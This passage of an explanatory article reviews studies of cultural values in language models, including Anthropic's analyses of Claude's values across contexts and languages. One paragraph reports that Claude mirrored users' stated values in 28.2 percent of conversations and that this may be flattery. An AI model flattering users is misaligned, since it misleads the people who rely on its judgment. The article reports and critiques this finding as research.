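Five of the six differences are in the expected direction, but all are small on a scale from −2 to 2. On every dimension, the two American models differ from each other by more than the two groups do. DeepSeek is closer to Llama than to Qwen on five of the six dimensions. Negru and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek and Qwen may capture different but equally valid sides of Chinese culture, but almost any result could count as a match under that explanation.

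The labels are another weakness. The same four models were used to assign each statement to a dimension and to determine what agreement means. Four people checked a sample and confirmed 95 percent of the relevance labels, but they often disagreed with one another about the scores. No Chinese speaker checked the translations. In the tests with Hofstede's own questionnaire, Sukiennik and colleagues found no sign that models are biased towards their home country, and DeepSeek-V3 was one of the closest to the United States. The evidence so far doesn't support inferring a model's values from its developer's nationality.

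### What real conversations can show

Researchers still select the tasks when they take real queries from a forum or, like Khan and colleagues, have models rate cover letters. Records of deployed systems instead show what a model wrote to people who wanted an answer.

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied hundreds of thousands of anonymised conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models. They used a language model to label the values in Claude's replies and identified 3,307, including "transparency" and "harm prevention". They found that a few values, such as transparency, appeared in most contexts, but many depended on the context. VentureBeat's *Anthropic just analyzed 700,000 Claude conversations* describes how the values changed between relationship advice, history and marketing.

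Anthropic reports that Claude's replies strongly supported users' own values in 28.2 percent of conversations. When a user mentioned a value such as authenticity, the reply was disproportionately likely to mention it too. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from these results when such mirroring is appropriate and when it is flattery.

For the same reason, nobody can read a default orientation straight from such data. People in different countries ask for different things. Suppose that Claude's replies are warm in 80 percent of conversations about emotional support and in 30 percent of all others, *whatever* the language. In this invented example, each language has 1,000 conversations:

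| | Support conversations | Other conversations | Warm replies overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 600, of which 480 warm | 400, of which 120 warm | 60% |
| Russian | 200, of which 160 warm | 800, of which 240 warm | 40% |

Claude looks much warmer in Hindi, but only because more Hindi speakers asked for support.

A later Anthropic study, *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026), tried to remove this effect by adjusting for the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed. It covers 309,815 conversations that involved a subjective task, drawn in equal shares from three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. The researchers merged the earlier list into 339 values, had a Claude model mark each one as present or absent, and reduced the marks to four axes based on which values tend to appear together.

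After these adjustments, Claude's replies leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigour in English and Russian. They were most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Anthropic notes that two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could get different impressions of it. The company doesn't know the cause, but languages differ in the amount and kind of training data and in their norms of polite conversation.

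The differences between models were clear but small. On the axis from deference to caution, Opus 4.7 was 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 towards deference. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the models did not differ. The four axes together account for only 15 percent of the variation between conversations.

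Adjusting for the task helps less when the task categories are broad. Two requests may both count as "feedback on a plan" even though one user asks for blunt criticism and the other is plainly nervous. Adjusting for users' values may remove some of the effect under study, because what users say in a long conversation depends partly on what Claude has already told them.

The labels may also have been applied inconsistently across languages. Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, assigned them, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. If it labeled a polite formula that is routine in Hindi as warmth, Hindi replies would be rated warmer than Hindi speakers find them. Anthropic tested for this by translating 800 conversations into eight languages but could not rule out some remaining bias.

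Even if the labels are right, they don't place Claude on a cultural map. The study has no human replies for comparison, and a language such as Arabic or English is spoken in many countries. The axes also measure different things from those of Hofstede, Schwartz, or Inglehart and Welzel. For example, a reply can be warm whether it tells a teenager to obey her parents or to make up her own mind.
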